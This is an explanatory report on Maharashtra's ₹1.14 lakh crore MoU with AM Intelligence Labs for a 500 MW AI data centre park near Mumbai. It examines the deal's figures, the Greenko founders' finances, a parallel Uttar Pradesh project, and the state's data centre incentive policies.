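# Maharashtra's ₹1.14 lakh crore agreement with AM Intelligence Labs for an AI data centre park near Mumbai

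## What Maharashtra signed in May 2026

On 14 May 2026 the government of Maharashtra, the western Indian state whose capital is Mumbai, signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with AM Intelligence Labs Private Limited, a company set up by the founders of the renewable-energy group Greenko. The MoU, a statement of what the two parties intend to do, proposes an investment of ₹1.14 lakh crore, about $12 billion, in an "Integrated Green Data Centre Park" and an "AI Compute Hub". Both would be in the Mumbai Metropolitan Region, which covers Mumbai and surrounding areas, including Thane, Navi Mumbai and parts of Raigad. Devendra Fadnavis, the state's chief minister, attended the signing.

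*Maharashtra signs Rs 1.14 Lakh Crore AI data Centre deal* (2026), a report by the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) in Telangana Today, lists the terms from the state's official release. The site would have a capacity of 500 megawatts (MW) and hold 250,000 AI chips. The company would finish a first phase of 200 MW by 2028 and a second of 300 MW by 2030. The whole project would run on renewable energy.

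Officials placed the project under two state policies. The Information Technology Policy of 2023 makes data centres and data centre parks a focus area, with incentives and a single window for applications, according to the lawyers Shetty and Chandra (2026) in *Green data centres in India*. The Green Integrated Data Centre Park Policy of 2024 created special subsidies for a category of very large sites. To qualify, a park needs at least 500 MW of capacity and ₹30,000 crore of investment over ten years, according to Construction World's *Maharashtra to establish Green Integrated Data Centre Parks*. The AM Intelligence Labs proposal exactly meets the minimum capacity and has nearly four times the minimum investment.

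Maharashtra signed the agreement on 14 May 2026, while changes to its 2024 policy were approved but not yet in force. A cabinet sub-committee had approved them on 22 April, and the state issued them on 9 June through a Government Resolution (a formal order that puts a policy into effect), according to Power Peak Digest's *Maharashtra expands green data center park policy statewide*. One change cut the share of green power that a park must use for its core operations from 100 per cent to 51 per cent. The agreement's promise of all-renewable power therefore matched the rule in force at signing but exceeded the one that replaced it less than four weeks later.

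### How to read the figures

A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so ₹1.14 lakh crore is ₹1.14 trillion. Indian commas follow the same units, so the sum may appear as ₹1,14,000 crore rather than ₹114,000 crore. The chip count in the official release, 2.5 lakh, is 250,000. The dollar conversion uses a rate of roughly ₹95 to the dollar, which is implied by W.Media's *Maharashtra issues Letter of Intent to AirTrunk* (2026), where ₹2 lakh crore is about $21 billion.

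A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. An AI data centre generally houses tens of thousands of servers, with chips that run extremely hot (Krishnan, 2026, *India woos global tech, bets big on AI data centers*). A data centre park is an estate where such buildings share land, power and network connections. Often one company develops the estate and others operate on it. The property firm Lodha plans to act as developer for several data centre companies at Palava, outside Mumbai, according to Realty & More's *Maharashtra Govt and Lodha Developers sign Rs 30K-Crore MoU* (2025).

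The chips would go into the compute hub. AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Training an AI model means passing large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, after each batch. Training a big model can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks. Running the finished model takes the same sort of arithmetic for every answer. APAC Media (2026) reported that the state expects the hub to support model training, cloud-based AI services and large-scale data processing.

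In February 2026, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the country's computing capacity at 38,000 GPUs, with another 20,000 due within weeks, according to the Press Information Bureau's *भारत का एआई गौरव* (2026) ("India's AI pride"). The Maharashtra site alone would hold a quarter of a million chips, more than four times the combined total, though the minister's count probably leaves out chips in private hands.

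Developers size data centres in megawatts because electricity and cooling limit how many chips a site can run. A megawatt is one million watts, about what a thousand small electric heaters draw at once. Spread over 250,000 chips, 500 MW allows 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for everything else on the site. Some developers quote only the "IT load", the power that goes to the computers, which excludes cooling. Officials did not specify whether their figure includes cooling.

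*India Data Centre Market Update*, by the property consultancy Knight Frank, reported 322.4 MW under construction and more than 8,000 MW that companies had committed or planned. The Maharashtra park would be larger than all the capacity under construction in that count, but for now it is at the committed or planned stage.

### The 8,000 jobs

Every report of the signing gives a figure of 8,000 jobs, but the reports differ on whether this covers only jobs at the project itself (direct jobs) or also those at suppliers, contractors and other businesses it supports (indirect jobs). PTI reported 8,000 direct jobs plus an unstated number of indirect ones. The Mumbai newspaper Free Press Journal included both kinds in the 8,000. CIO Insider's *Maharashtra Signs Rs 1.14 Lakh Crore AI Data Centre MoU* (2026) lists all 8,000 as direct and does not mention indirect jobs.

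| Report | Lasting jobs | Construction jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Telangana Today (PTI) | around 8,000 direct, plus "several indirect" | nearly 2,000 |
| Free Press Journal | around 8,000, direct and indirect together | nearly 2,000 |
| CIO Insider | around 8,000 direct | nearly 2,000 |
| APAC Media | around 8,000, kind not stated | not stated |

The ₹114,000 crore investment comes to ₹14.25 crore, or about $1.5 million, for each of the 8,000 jobs. Including the temporary construction jobs lowers this to ₹11.4 crore per job.

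That is a lot of money per job compared with the state's other agreements. The 67 agreements that Maharashtra signed in October 2026 average ₹2.9 crore per job, and those from the 2025 World Economic Forum meeting in Davos average ₹1 crore, according to Business Standard's *Maharashtra's ₹8.6 trn litmus test* (2026). Factories employ far more people for the same money. The electronics manufacturer Jabil expects about 4,000 direct jobs from ₹1,500 crore in Pune, or less than ₹0.4 crore per job, according to India Gazette's *Maharashtra govt signs MoUs worth Rs 4,080 crore in electronic, logistic sectors*.

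However, 8,000 jobs looks high compared with other data centres. In June 2026 the JW Global group signed an MoU with Maharashtra that included an AI campus and a 1.4 gigawatt data centre for ₹113,907 crore, almost the same sum. It expects 750 permanent jobs there and up to 10,000 in construction, according to SSMB's *Maharashtra Signs ₹1.75 Lakh Crore MoUs in Energy, Steel* (2026). In 2024 the state estimated that its park policy would create about 500 direct and 3,000 indirect jobs from ₹1.6 lakh crore, Construction World reported. At that ratio, ₹1.14 lakh crore would create roughly 360 direct and 2,100 indirect jobs.

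So 8,000 direct jobs would be more than twenty times what the state's earlier estimate implies. The Free Press Journal's reading, which includes indirect jobs in the total, is more plausible but still about three times the earlier ratio. Officials mentioned software engineers, data scientists and operations staff. Operations staff must work on site, but engineers and data scientists can use the data centre's chips from anywhere, and officials did not say how many engineers and data scientists the company would employ in Maharashtra.

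### From an MoU to a working data centre

An MoU normally obliges neither side to build, buy or pay, and parties often say so. In January 2026 the Government of Telangana (2026), another Indian state, described its agreement with the chip company Blaize as non-binding. IANS's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil plan to build mega AI, data centre infra platform* (2026) reports that the Adani group and Jabil used the same word in October for a proposed equipment venture. An MoU's legal force depends on its wording, and it can contain binding clauses, such as on confidentiality. No report of the Maharashtra signing mentions any binding clauses.

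A company that signs mainly gets official help with land and permissions. Signing alone does not release any subsidy, because incentives for a park begin only after investors have put ₹10,000 crore into it, according to Telecom Review Asia's *Maharashtra approves green data centre parks to boost digital infrastructure*.

Between the signature and a running data centre lie several further steps, usually in something like this order.

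1. Both sides sign the MoU, which records the intention, the proposed sum and the target dates.

2. A state body issues a letter of intent for land. This is a written indication that it means to allot a site, and it comes before any lease. Maharashtra exchanged one in June 2026 with the data centre company AirTrunk, for land in Raigad, W.Media reported. AM Group, the wider business to which AM Intelligence belongs, has taken this step in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. Its affiliate there received a letter covering the first 350 MW of a 1 gigawatt project about four weeks after the MoU, according to pv magazine India's *AM Group commences development of 1 GW AI compute facility* (2026).

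3. The government approves the specific project by formal order. One example from Andhra Pradesh, in the south-east, is the August 2026 order for AM AI Factory. It covers an investment of ₹31,387 crore at Amanam village and up to 1,000 jobs, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026).

4. The developer secures a grid connection, a power supply and permits. Shetty and Chandra list building approvals, fire safety, municipal water or groundwater permissions, sewage and effluent compliance and consents from pollution control boards, and in some cases coastal or environmental clearance. The developer also has to arrange its renewable power. It can buy from a chosen generator over the public grid, which Indian law calls open access, or take a stake in plants that supply it.

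5. Lenders and shareholders commit the money. They will want to see title to the land, a price for power and customers who have agreed to pay, so this step leans heavily on the earlier ones.

6. The company places binding orders for equipment. AM Intelligence has done this for its first AI data centre, in Hyderabad, with an order for about 9,000 Nvidia chips, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System*. In October 2026 it announced firm orders for 20,000 more, as reported in Rediff's *AM Intelligence To Invest Over $20 Billion In AI Data Centres* (2026).

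7. Contractors build the site, install and test the machines, and switch them on, often one block at a time.

The steps can overlap. For example, a company may order scarce chips well before its building is ready. Some projects also move fast. The data centre operator STT GDC signed a ₹5,000 crore MoU with Maharashtra in October 2025 and had broken ground at Palava by March 2026, according to W.Media's *STT GDC India breaks ground for data center campus in Palava*. That campus starts at 50 MW, a quarter of the capacity of AM Intelligence Labs' first phase.

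Many agreements never get that far. Business Standard reported Fadnavis as saying that around 55 per cent of Maharashtra's agreements turn into investments, compared with 35 per cent nationally, and that the rate is more than 75 per cent for those from Davos in 2025. The chief minister's own figures appear to count agreements, not rupees. If small projects go ahead more often than large ones, the share of promised money that is invested will be lower than the share of agreements that go ahead. Land is a common obstacle. In August 2026 Fadnavis told officials to speed up the acquisition of about 66,000 acres for the state's industrial development corporation. Farmers near Bhiwandi, north-east of Mumbai, were among those resisting.

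### What the announcement left out

The four reports of the signing give no location narrower than the Mumbai Metropolitan Region. By contrast, Maharashtra's agreement with Lodha covered 370 acres at Palava, according to The Realty Today's *₹30,000-crore MoU signed between Maharashtra Govt and Lodha Developers*, and a logistics agreement in June 2026 specified 25 hectares in the port area at Uran. Nobody can judge the AI park's grid connection, water supply or permits without knowing its site.

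The project's size may not be based on a particular site either. AM Group had earlier announced a project in Uttar Pradesh with 1 gigawatt of capacity, about 500,000 chips and $25 billion of investment, to be completed in stages between 2028 and 2030. The Maharashtra figures are half of these, with the same dates. Most likely, the group sized the Maharashtra project using a standard ratio of about 500 chips and $25 million per megawatt, before it had a site.

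The reports do not identify the maker or model of the chips, which matters because prices and power needs differ widely between generations. They also do not divide the ₹1.14 lakh crore between chips, buildings and power supply. They do not describe the expected customers, whereas for Uttar Pradesh AM Group described the kinds it had in mind, including global cloud companies and leading AI laboratories. None of the four accounts names a lender or indicates how much the founders would invest themselves.

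Officials promised renewable power but did not name a wind, solar or hydroelectric plant, a storage project or a supplier. The companies were more specific about Uttar Pradesh, where they described the supply as carbon-free and as owned and operated within the group, DataCenterNews reported. Greenko's plants may be meant to supply Mumbai too, but neither the state nor the company committed them to it in May.

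The reports also mention no penalty if AM Intelligence Labs misses its 2028 and 2030 targets or builds nothing.

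## How Greenko's founders moved into AI computing

Anil Chalamalasetty and Mahesh Kolli, who lead AM Group, became known through Greenko, which has been in renewable energy since 2006. Greenko grew by both building and buying plants. It has acquired more than 4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, including a hydroelectric plant of about 1.2 GW in the Himalayan state of Sikkim, according to CARE Ratings' *Greenko AP01 IREP Wind Private Limited* (2026).

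Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, took control of Greenko by buying a majority interest for about £162.8 million, a deal it announced in October 2015 (GIC, 2015). Chalamalasetty stayed on as chief executive and Kolli as president.

The two founders also built a separate business outside Greenko, first called AM Green. Its main product is to be green ammonia, made with hydrogen split from water using renewable electricity. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that AM Green aimed to produce 5 million tonnes a year and was building a first plant of 1 million tonnes at Kakinada, on the coast of Andhra Pradesh. AM Group (2026) lists the same plant as its own, along with plans for aluminium, caustic soda and aviation fuel, so AM Group appears to be a newer name for the same business or for a group that includes it.

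The founders added AI to their list of businesses in January 2026. The computing business has since gone by several names, including AMG AI Labs, AM AI Labs and AM Intelligence Labs. It is not clear which of the founders' holding companies owns its shares.

### Who owns Greenko

AM Group is a platform backed by Greenko's founders, according to pv magazine India, which fits the shareholdings that CARE Ratings lists. Some other sources wrongly describe the group as Greenko's owner. OXMIQ Labs (2026), a Californian chip design company that works with AM Intelligence, called AM Group the "parent of Greenko", and Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026) placed AM Intelligence in "the group that owns" Greenko.

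| Shareholder in Greenko Energy Holdings | Stake | Board seats |
|---|---|---|
| GIC | 58% | 4 |
| Founders, through several companies | 25% | 2 |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | 15% | 1 |
| Orix, a Japanese finance company | 2% | 1 |
| Independent directors | none | 5 |

AM Group is a sister company of Greenko, with the same founders but a different set of owners. CARE Ratings expects GIC to keep more than 51 per cent of Greenko. Moody's rates Greenko two notches higher than it otherwise would because it expects GIC to help if needed, according to BondbloX's *Greenko Downgraded to Ba3 by Moody's*. That expectation applies to Greenko, so a lender to AM Intelligence could not rely on it.

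The founders borrowed heavily to raise their stake in Greenko to 25 per cent. They held about 8 per cent before June 2025, when they agreed to buy another 17.5 per cent from Orix for $1.28 billion. Joshi (2025), in *ORIX Re-Enters Deal to Transfer 17.5% Stake in Greenko Energy*, reported that Orix would put about $731 million back into the founders' business through notes that convert into shares of AM Green's parent company in Luxembourg. The founders sought a loan of about $660 million to pay the rest and refinance older debt.

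The founders first planned to buy Orix's entire 20 per cent stake in Greenko with a loan of around $800 million, but the loan failed to close and Orix called off the sale in April 2025. Investors worried about Greenko's debts, delays at its main storage project and how the founders would repay. After two prospective lenders dropped out, the founders raised the interest rate they offered from 12 to 14 per cent. Construction World's *Greenko Founders Secure $650 Million Loan to Reclaim Stake* put the final amount at $650 million and listed BlackRock, Nomura and Keppel Credit among the lenders.

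The loan runs for two years, and the founders pay no cash interest until the end. At 14 per cent, they would owe roughly $850 million by mid-2027. Orix can also require them to buy its remaining Greenko shares for $180 million at about that time, and $130 million of its notes about six months later. These payments total more than $1.1 billion and could all fall due before the first phase in Maharashtra is supposed to open in 2028. The founders planned to pay by selling new shares in AM Green, Joshi reported. They pledged their 25 per cent of Greenko as security.

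The price Orix accepted values all of Greenko's shares at about $7.3 billion and the founders' quarter at about $1.8 billion. Subtracting what they would owe on the loan in 2027 leaves around $1 billion, compared with the $12 billion in the Maharashtra plan. They have other assets. Bhaskar (2025) reports in *Japan's Orix to Sell Stake in Greenko to AM Green* that Orix's notes amount to 10 per cent of AM Green, which implies that AM Green was worth more than $7 billion. But that value includes the Greenko shares and depends partly on factories that AM Green has yet to finish. Outside investors and lenders would almost certainly have to supply most of the money for the Maharashtra plan.

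### Greenko's debts

Greenko itself is too indebted to pay for an AI park. Its net debt in March 2025 was 13.7 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), up from 9.4 times a year before. Part of this debt paid for storage plants that had not begun to earn, so the ratio overstates the burden on the plants already running. Even so, Fitch expected Greenko's EBITDA to be only 0.9 times its net interest in the year to March 2026, and 1.4 times the year after, according to BondbloX's *Greenko Downgraded to BB by Fitch*.

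In December 2025 CARE cut its rating of a main Greenko subsidiary from A+ to A. CARE Ratings' *Greenko Energies Private Limited* (2025) gives the reasons. The Sikkim plant was still out of service, and its repair was behind schedule. Greenko had finished building a 1,680 MW project in Andhra Pradesh but was still waiting for approvals for 480 MW of it, months after CARE had expected the project to open. Customers were also slow to pay. They owed Greenko ₹4,444 crore in September 2025, much of it overdue from Andhra Pradesh's electricity distributors.

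Greenko also has seven projects of its own under way that combine pumped storage (which stores electricity by pumping water uphill) with wind and solar plants. Together they will cost about ₹85,000 crore. The Maharashtra park would cost a third more than all seven. In September 2025, Greenko had about ₹4,060 crore in cash, and its shareholders had promised about $630 million more that it had not yet drawn.

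Greenko's founders may have to put money into Greenko as well as into AI. The company usually relies on its shareholders to fund around a quarter of its investment, and AM Green may be less able to help than Orix was, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Sharon Chen said, Construction World reported. A share sale could ease the strain. Greenko was considering a Mumbai listing that could raise up to $1 billion but had not formally appointed advisers, according to the PE Insights article *GIC-backed renewable developer Greenko lines up potential $1bn IPO*.

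### Capacity in operation and the advertised 50 GW

OXMIQ Labs described Greenko as having "50 GW of renewable capacity", and pv magazine India repeated the figure. The 50 GW is an ambition, not existing capacity. Two months before OXMIQ's announcement, AM Group had written that Greenko "will be" a 50 GW platform.

The best figure for Greenko's operating capacity is CARE's 6.7 GW in September 2025, made up of 3.2 GW of wind, 2.0 GW of hydroelectric and 1.5 GW of solar. At least 15 GW more was under construction. Other counts are higher. Mercom India's *ORIX to Sell 17.5% Stake in Greenko to AM Green* put installed capacity at 7.3 GW in mid-2025, and Renewable Watch's *AM Green acquires stake in Greenko Energy from ORIX* (2025) gave more than 10 GW, including pumped storage. PE Insights reported roughly 11 GW in operation and about 20 GW under construction.

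Greenko may well have opened new plants since September 2025, but it is hard to get from CARE's figure to 11 GW. Adding the 480 MW awaiting approval and a 2.1 GW solar project awaiting transmission lines would bring CARE's total to about 9.3 GW. The higher counts may include plants that were finished but not yet running commercially. The highest count of plants in operation and under construction is 31 GW, so the 50 GW must include projects Greenko has not started to build.

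Wind and solar plants also run well below full capacity most of the time. Greenko's plants produced 23 to 25 per cent of their theoretical maximum in the year to March 2025. At that rate, 6.7 GW of capacity produces about 1.6 GW on average, and Greenko has already sold most of it under long-term contracts.

### Why the founders want to sell computing

AM Group calls its business case "electron to token". A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model processes and generates. The group wants to own the whole chain, from the power plant to the data centre, its chips and the software that produces the tokens. Customers could rent a block of machines or just buy the tokens. In February 2026, Chalamalasetty described the goal as "the lowest cost, most efficient AI tokens on the planet", as quoted in INDToday's *AM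 Group Commences Development Of Gigawatt Scale AI Compute Hub*.

Computing appeals to power companies because it can bring in far more from each unit of electricity than selling the electricity does. Greenko earns an average of about ₹4.9 per unit (one kilowatt-hour), and new renewable projects in India now bid less than ₹3. Greenko's customers are also often state distributors with weak finances, so a data centre that paid on time could be a better buyer.

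The Maharashtra figures give a rough idea of how much more a unit of electricity would have to earn if it were used for computing instead of sold. At the planned 2 kilowatts per chip, each chip would use two units an hour, worth ₹9.8 at Greenko's average price. The investment comes to ₹45.6 lakh per chip. If the company had to recover that over five years of constant use, each chip would need to earn ₹104 an hour on top of the price of its electricity. The total is about ₹57 per unit of electricity, nearly 12 times what Greenko gets for selling it.

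This is only an illustration. Interest, staff and idle machines would push the figure up, while buildings and power equipment that last longer than five years would bring it down. But most of the extra revenue pays for the chips, so it is not all profit. Electricity is only about 9 per cent of the cost in this example, so even free power would not make up for paying 10 per cent too much for everything else, or for leaving a tenth of the chips idle. Access to a large supply of power may help the group more than a low price for it, if rivals have to wait years for a connection.

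Chalamalasetty promised tokens "powered by clean energy we own and operate", but that energy may come from Greenko, which is mostly owned by GIC and the Abu Dhabi fund. These investors would lose money if Greenko sold power below the market price to AM Group, the founders' other company, and they have five board seats to the founders' two. AM Group could avoid the conflict by building its own plants, at further expense.

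Chalamalasetty cited the group's record in green hydrogen and ammonia, saying it had set out to make the world's cheapest molecules and was doing so. But in January, AM Group still listed its first large ammonia plant as under construction.

### The Uttar Pradesh project

The group's first big AI plan was the 1 GW, $25 billion project in Uttar Pradesh, which borders Delhi. The group signed an MoU for it with Invest UP, the state's investment agency, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. The data centre would be in the Greater Noida region, according to IANS's *AM Green Group signs MoU with Uttar Pradesh*.

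This was an enormous project for Uttar Pradesh. Companies had committed to a total of 644 MW under the state's 2021 data centre policy, for nearly ₹21,000 crore, according to *Beyond IT parks* (Sharma, 2026). That is about ₹33 crore per megawatt. The Maharashtra agreement comes to ₹228 crore per megawatt, about seven times as much, probably because the older figures mostly cover buildings and power equipment and leave out the AI chips.

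On 12 February, the Yamuna Expressway Industrial Development Authority, which develops land near the new Noida airport, gave AM Group a letter of intent for 289 acres. According to Rahul M (2026), in *Yogi Govt Clears Mega AI Data Hub On 289 Acres*, 114 acres are in Sector 28 and 175 are in Sector 8D. The land is for two phases of 150 MW and 200 MW, which the company promised to have running by 2028. At the same rate of land use, the Maharashtra park's 500 MW would need a little over 410 acres.

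In March the partners brought the schedule forward. OXMIQ Labs wrote that the first phase was "in active execution" and that the initial capacity would come online by the end of 2027. However, there is no public evidence of building work. In September the authority was only starting to look for a consultant to plan roads, sewers, drinking water and electricity inside Sectors 8 and 8D, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). The newspaper did not name AM Group among the companies with plots there, but its list was incomplete, so AM Group may have one. Still, the larger part of the project's land had no internal services 15 months before the first machines were supposed to run.

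Sector 28 may be further along, and the company could start there. But there is no public record of a lease or construction on either site, and the letter of intent is the last confirmed step. Meanwhile, by August the company was planning 1 GW across India, the United States, Finland and Malaysia, starting in Hyderabad, Free Press Journal reported. Andhra Pradesh also approved a separate project near Visakhapatnam that month.

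### OXMIQ and the 2 GW target

AM Group, which had never run a large AI data centre, brought in OXMIQ Labs in March 2026 to help design one. OXMIQ's founder, Raja Koduri, previously held senior posts at Apple and the chipmakers AMD and Intel. OXMIQ is to work out how the computers fit together as a system, including the layout of racks, the links between chips and the software that shares out the work. It is also to work out which hardware to use as new generations arrive and how to secure the supply.

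OXMIQ also licenses chip designs to other companies and sells software that runs on chips from different makers, so it has a commercial interest in some of the choices it advises on. Its announcement did not include an order for its own chips, and specific projects were subject to further agreements. AM Intelligence's first firm orders have gone to Nvidia.

The company has also hired from the chip industry. In February it said its leadership team had more than 300 years of combined experience at Apple, AMD, Nvidia, Cisco and Intel, but did not name anyone. That figure is hard to assess without the number of people or their roles.

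The company raised its target to 2 GW by 2030 when it formed the OXMIQ partnership. Uttar Pradesh was to host the first 1 GW, so the company needed somewhere to put the other 1 GW. Two months later, Maharashtra agreed to host 500 MW.

### How the Maharashtra figures may have come about

The Maharashtra agreement follows the Uttar Pradesh one closely.

| | Uttar Pradesh | Maharashtra | Maharashtra as a share |
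|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 50% |
| AI chips | about 500,000 | 250,000 | 50% |
| Investment | about $25 billion | about $12 billion | 48% |
| Capacity due by 2028 | 350 MW | 200 MW | 57% |
| Full capacity due | 2030 | 2030 | same year |

The small difference in the amounts may come from the exchange rate. ₹1.14 lakh crore is exactly half of $25 billion at ₹91.2 to the dollar, so the company may have used an earlier or rounded rate. Only the phases don't fit the pattern.

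Neither the company nor the state has explained how it arrived at the May figures, but the most likely explanation is that they started with the power capacity. Half of the Uttar Pradesh project's capacity is exactly 500 MW, the minimum for Maharashtra's special subsidies. They would then have halved the earlier plan's number of chips and cost to match. This is an inference from the numbers, and the company may have done detailed work it has not published.

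The figures would also match if the company plans to repeat one standard block of buildings and machines at every site. Uttar Pradesh's data centre policy, approved in 2026, uses a similar ratio, with a target of ₹4.9 lakh crore for 2 GW, or ₹245 crore per megawatt. The group's figure may therefore reflect a common planning assumption, unless the state took its ratio from the group's own project. Land, grid connections and cooling will cost different amounts near Mumbai and Delhi, but the May total shows no sign of an adjustment for these differences.

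## What the state offers large data centre parks

Maharashtra's offer to the park is based on a 2023 general policy, a 2024 special scheme for very large parks, and two June 2026 orders that changed the scheme and put a tax exemption into effect.

### The 2023 policy

The state's Information Technology Policy, which took effect on 27 June 2023, exempts new data centres from stamp duty, a tax on property deals and loan documents. It also promised registered data centres a permanent exemption from electricity duty, the state's tax on power use. Developers can build in any planning zone, including residential and green zones, according to a lawyer's summary on Conventus Law.

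The policy also takes ₹1 off each unit of electricity for five years, but only for new data centres outside "Zone I", which covers the municipal corporations of the Mumbai and Pune regions, according to the tax website TaxGuru. A new data centre in Mumbai, Thane or Navi Mumbai got no such subsidy, though one in a rural part of Raigad might have. The state may have thought the cities needed less help, since it expected Mumbai's reliable power, undersea cable landings and trained staff to make the area a data centre hub for the Asia-Pacific region.

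The policy's target for new investment across the whole IT sector was ₹95,000 crore, less than the ₹1.14 lakh crore now proposed for AM Intelligence Labs' park alone, so officials did not have projects of this size in mind. The policy expires in June 2028, the year the company's first phase is due, unless a new one replaces it sooner. The later park scheme gives developers ten years to invest, so the state presumably intends approved parks to keep their benefits after 2028.

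### The 2024 park scheme

The Government Resolution (GR) of 9 October 2024 created the special category for very large parks and limited it to three, all in the Mumbai region. The scheme was to close once all three existed. Telecom Review Asia reported that each park could receive incentives for up to 20 years. The state also promised an uninterrupted water supply at a "reasonable tariff", according to w.media's *Maharashtra to develop 1.5 GW Green DC Parks* (2024).

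Incentives begin at ₹10,000 crore of investment. At its average investment of ₹228 crore per megawatt, AM Intelligence Labs would reach that threshold after equipping about 44 MW, less than a quarter of the first phase.

The state expected the three parks to cost ₹1.6 lakh crore together, or about ₹53,000 crore each. The AM Intelligence Labs park has the same capacity as one of them but would cost more than twice as much. The state's estimate probably left out some or all of the AI chips.

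A year later the state energy department let data centre parks in and around Mumbai generate and distribute their own power, as long as it was renewable, such as solar, wind or hydroelectric power, according to Construction World's *Maharashtra Allows Data Centres to Generate Green Power*. That suits a group that wants to own its whole power supply, but few places near Mumbai have room for plants as large as it would need.

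### The changes of June 2026

The GR of 9 June 2026 turned a small scheme for Mumbai into a large one for the whole state.

| Rule | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parks | 3 | 20 |
| Location | Mumbai region | anywhere in Maharashtra |
| Green power for core activities | 100% | at least 51% |
| Investment that counts towards eligibility | the developer's | the owner's, the developer's and that of companies in the park |
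| Land reserved for an incubation centre | 2% | none |

The state linked the expansion to a target of 30 to 40 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity by 2047, Power Peak Digest reported. Twenty parks of the minimum size would provide 10 GW, so reaching the target would require much bigger parks or many data centres outside the scheme.

The order also set out new subsidies. A park with ₹30,000 crore of investment gets ₹1 off each unit of electricity for ten years, and one with ₹60,000 crore or more gets it for 20 years. Parks in the higher bracket can claim an "Industrial Promotion Subsidy" equal to 75 per cent of their eligible fixed capital investment. Developers get help with interest on their loans. The new terms apply to future projects and to any that already had letters of approval under the 2024 scheme.

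The lower green minimum reflects how hard it is to supply renewable power around the clock, according to Shetty and Chandra. They expect states to move towards phased obligations, with companies measuring and reporting how much renewable power they use, rather than imposing the full requirement from the first day.

The state signed with AM Intelligence Labs after these changes were approved but before they were published. The dates alone are not evidence that the state favoured the company, since the approval came first and the terms are open to twenty parks and to developers who entered the scheme earlier. The extension to the rest of the state made no difference to a project already planned for the Mumbai region. The higher limit on the number of parks may have helped the company if other developers had already taken some of the first three places.

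The company still needs approval under the policy, and there is no public record of that approval. The park is planned at exactly 500 MW, the policy's minimum size, so even a small cut in capacity would disqualify it.

### The electricity-duty exemption

The 2023 policy promised data centres a permanent exemption from electricity duty, but the state still had to grant an exemption under its electricity-duty law. On 22 June 2026, it exempted new and existing data centres from all of the duty, but only for 20 years (Government of Maharashtra, 2026).

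The 20 years start when a data centre begins providing services. The state's electricity distribution company must inspect it every year, and the industries department must certify that it is eligible. The state will not refund duty that a company paid before the state approved the exemption.

The AI hub's classification could complicate its claim to the exemption. Under the notification, "emerging technologies" businesses generally cannot claim the exemption as data centres, and the 2023 policy includes artificial intelligence among those technologies. The hub should still qualify, because a building full of rented chips is much more like a data centre than an AI software business. It is less clear whether an AI company with its own machines in the park would qualify.

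The exemption must also fit within the annual and total limits on incentives under the two policies. The notification does not give the amounts. If the park reached a limit through other subsidies, the duty exemption might add nothing.

### What the power and loan subsidies are worth

A 500 MW park running at full load all year would use 4.38 billion units of electricity (500,000 kilowatts for 8,760 hours). In practice, data centres use less because operators keep spare capacity, machines sit idle and some are always under repair. An average load of 70 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a busy site.

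| Average load | Units a year | ₹1 subsidy a year | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.38 billion | ₹438 crore | ₹8,760 crore |
| 70% | 3.07 billion | ₹307 crore | ₹6,132 crore |
| 50% | 2.19 billion | ₹219 crore | ₹4,380 crore |

These totals assume that all 500 MW runs for the full 20 years. If the subsidy began with the first 200 MW in 2028 and the rest opened two years later, the 70 per cent total would be about ₹5,760 crore. The value today is lower because most of the money arrives many years from now. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the full ₹6,132 crore is worth about ₹2,600 crore at the start.

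The subsidy of one rupee a unit would cut the power bill substantially, since it is about a fifth of Greenko's average price, but it would have little effect on the price of computing. Each chip would need to earn roughly ₹114 an hour to cover its electricity and recover the investment over five years, and the subsidy would reduce that by only ₹2, or less than 2 per cent.

The company would get the 20-year subsidy, which starts at an investment of ₹60,000 crore, only if it built most of the park. The first phase is 40 per cent of the capacity, so its share of the investment would be about ₹45,600 crore, which is enough for the ten-year subsidy.

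It is also unclear from the published accounts of the GR which units of electricity the subsidy covers. A "tariff" subsidy might apply only to power bought from a distributor, in which case a park with its own power plants would gain less.

The loan subsidy is much smaller. The state will pay 4 percentage points of the interest on term loans for ten years, up to ₹25 crore a year. A loan of ₹625 crore would reach that limit. A developer can receive at most ₹250 crore over the ten years, about 0.2 per cent of the planned investment. If AM Intelligence Labs borrowed half of the ₹1.14 lakh crore, the subsidy would lower its average interest rate by about 0.04 percentage points.

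The duty exemption could be worth a lot more, depending on the rate the park would otherwise pay. Each 10 paise (a tenth of a rupee) of duty per unit comes to about ₹31 crore a year at 70 per cent load. If the duty were 50 paise, for example, the exemption would save about ₹3,070 crore over 20 years. The ₹1 subsidy and the help with interest would bring the total to roughly ₹9,450 crore, or about 8 per cent of the planned investment, though the limits on total incentives could reduce that amount.

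### The 75 per cent subsidy

The Industrial Promotion Subsidy could be worth far more than all the other incentives combined, or very little. It would reach its maximum of ₹85,500 crore, three-quarters of ₹1.14 lakh crore, only if the whole investment were eligible and no other limit applied.

Shetty and Chandra list the grant among the requirements that the state removed. This is probably a drafting error, since they describe the changes as broadening the incentives, and Power Peak Digest reports that large parks will be eligible for the grant. Neither account explains whether chips count as "eligible fixed capital", how the state would pay the grant, or what the annual limit is.

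Chips are probably most of the park's cost, so whether they count as eligible investment could change the subsidy several times over. Some signs suggest that they do count. The 2023 policy requires a data centre developer to invest in servers or other equipment as well as land and buildings, according to Conventus Law. For animation and gaming businesses, the same policy explicitly includes hardware in the investment that earns a subsidy. The 2026 order counts investment by companies inside a park, much of which is likely to be in computers.

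If the subsidy covered chips, the state would be paying for machines that may be out of date after about five years, under a scheme that runs for 20 years. It could reasonably count chips towards the ₹60,000 crore threshold but exclude them when calculating the subsidy.

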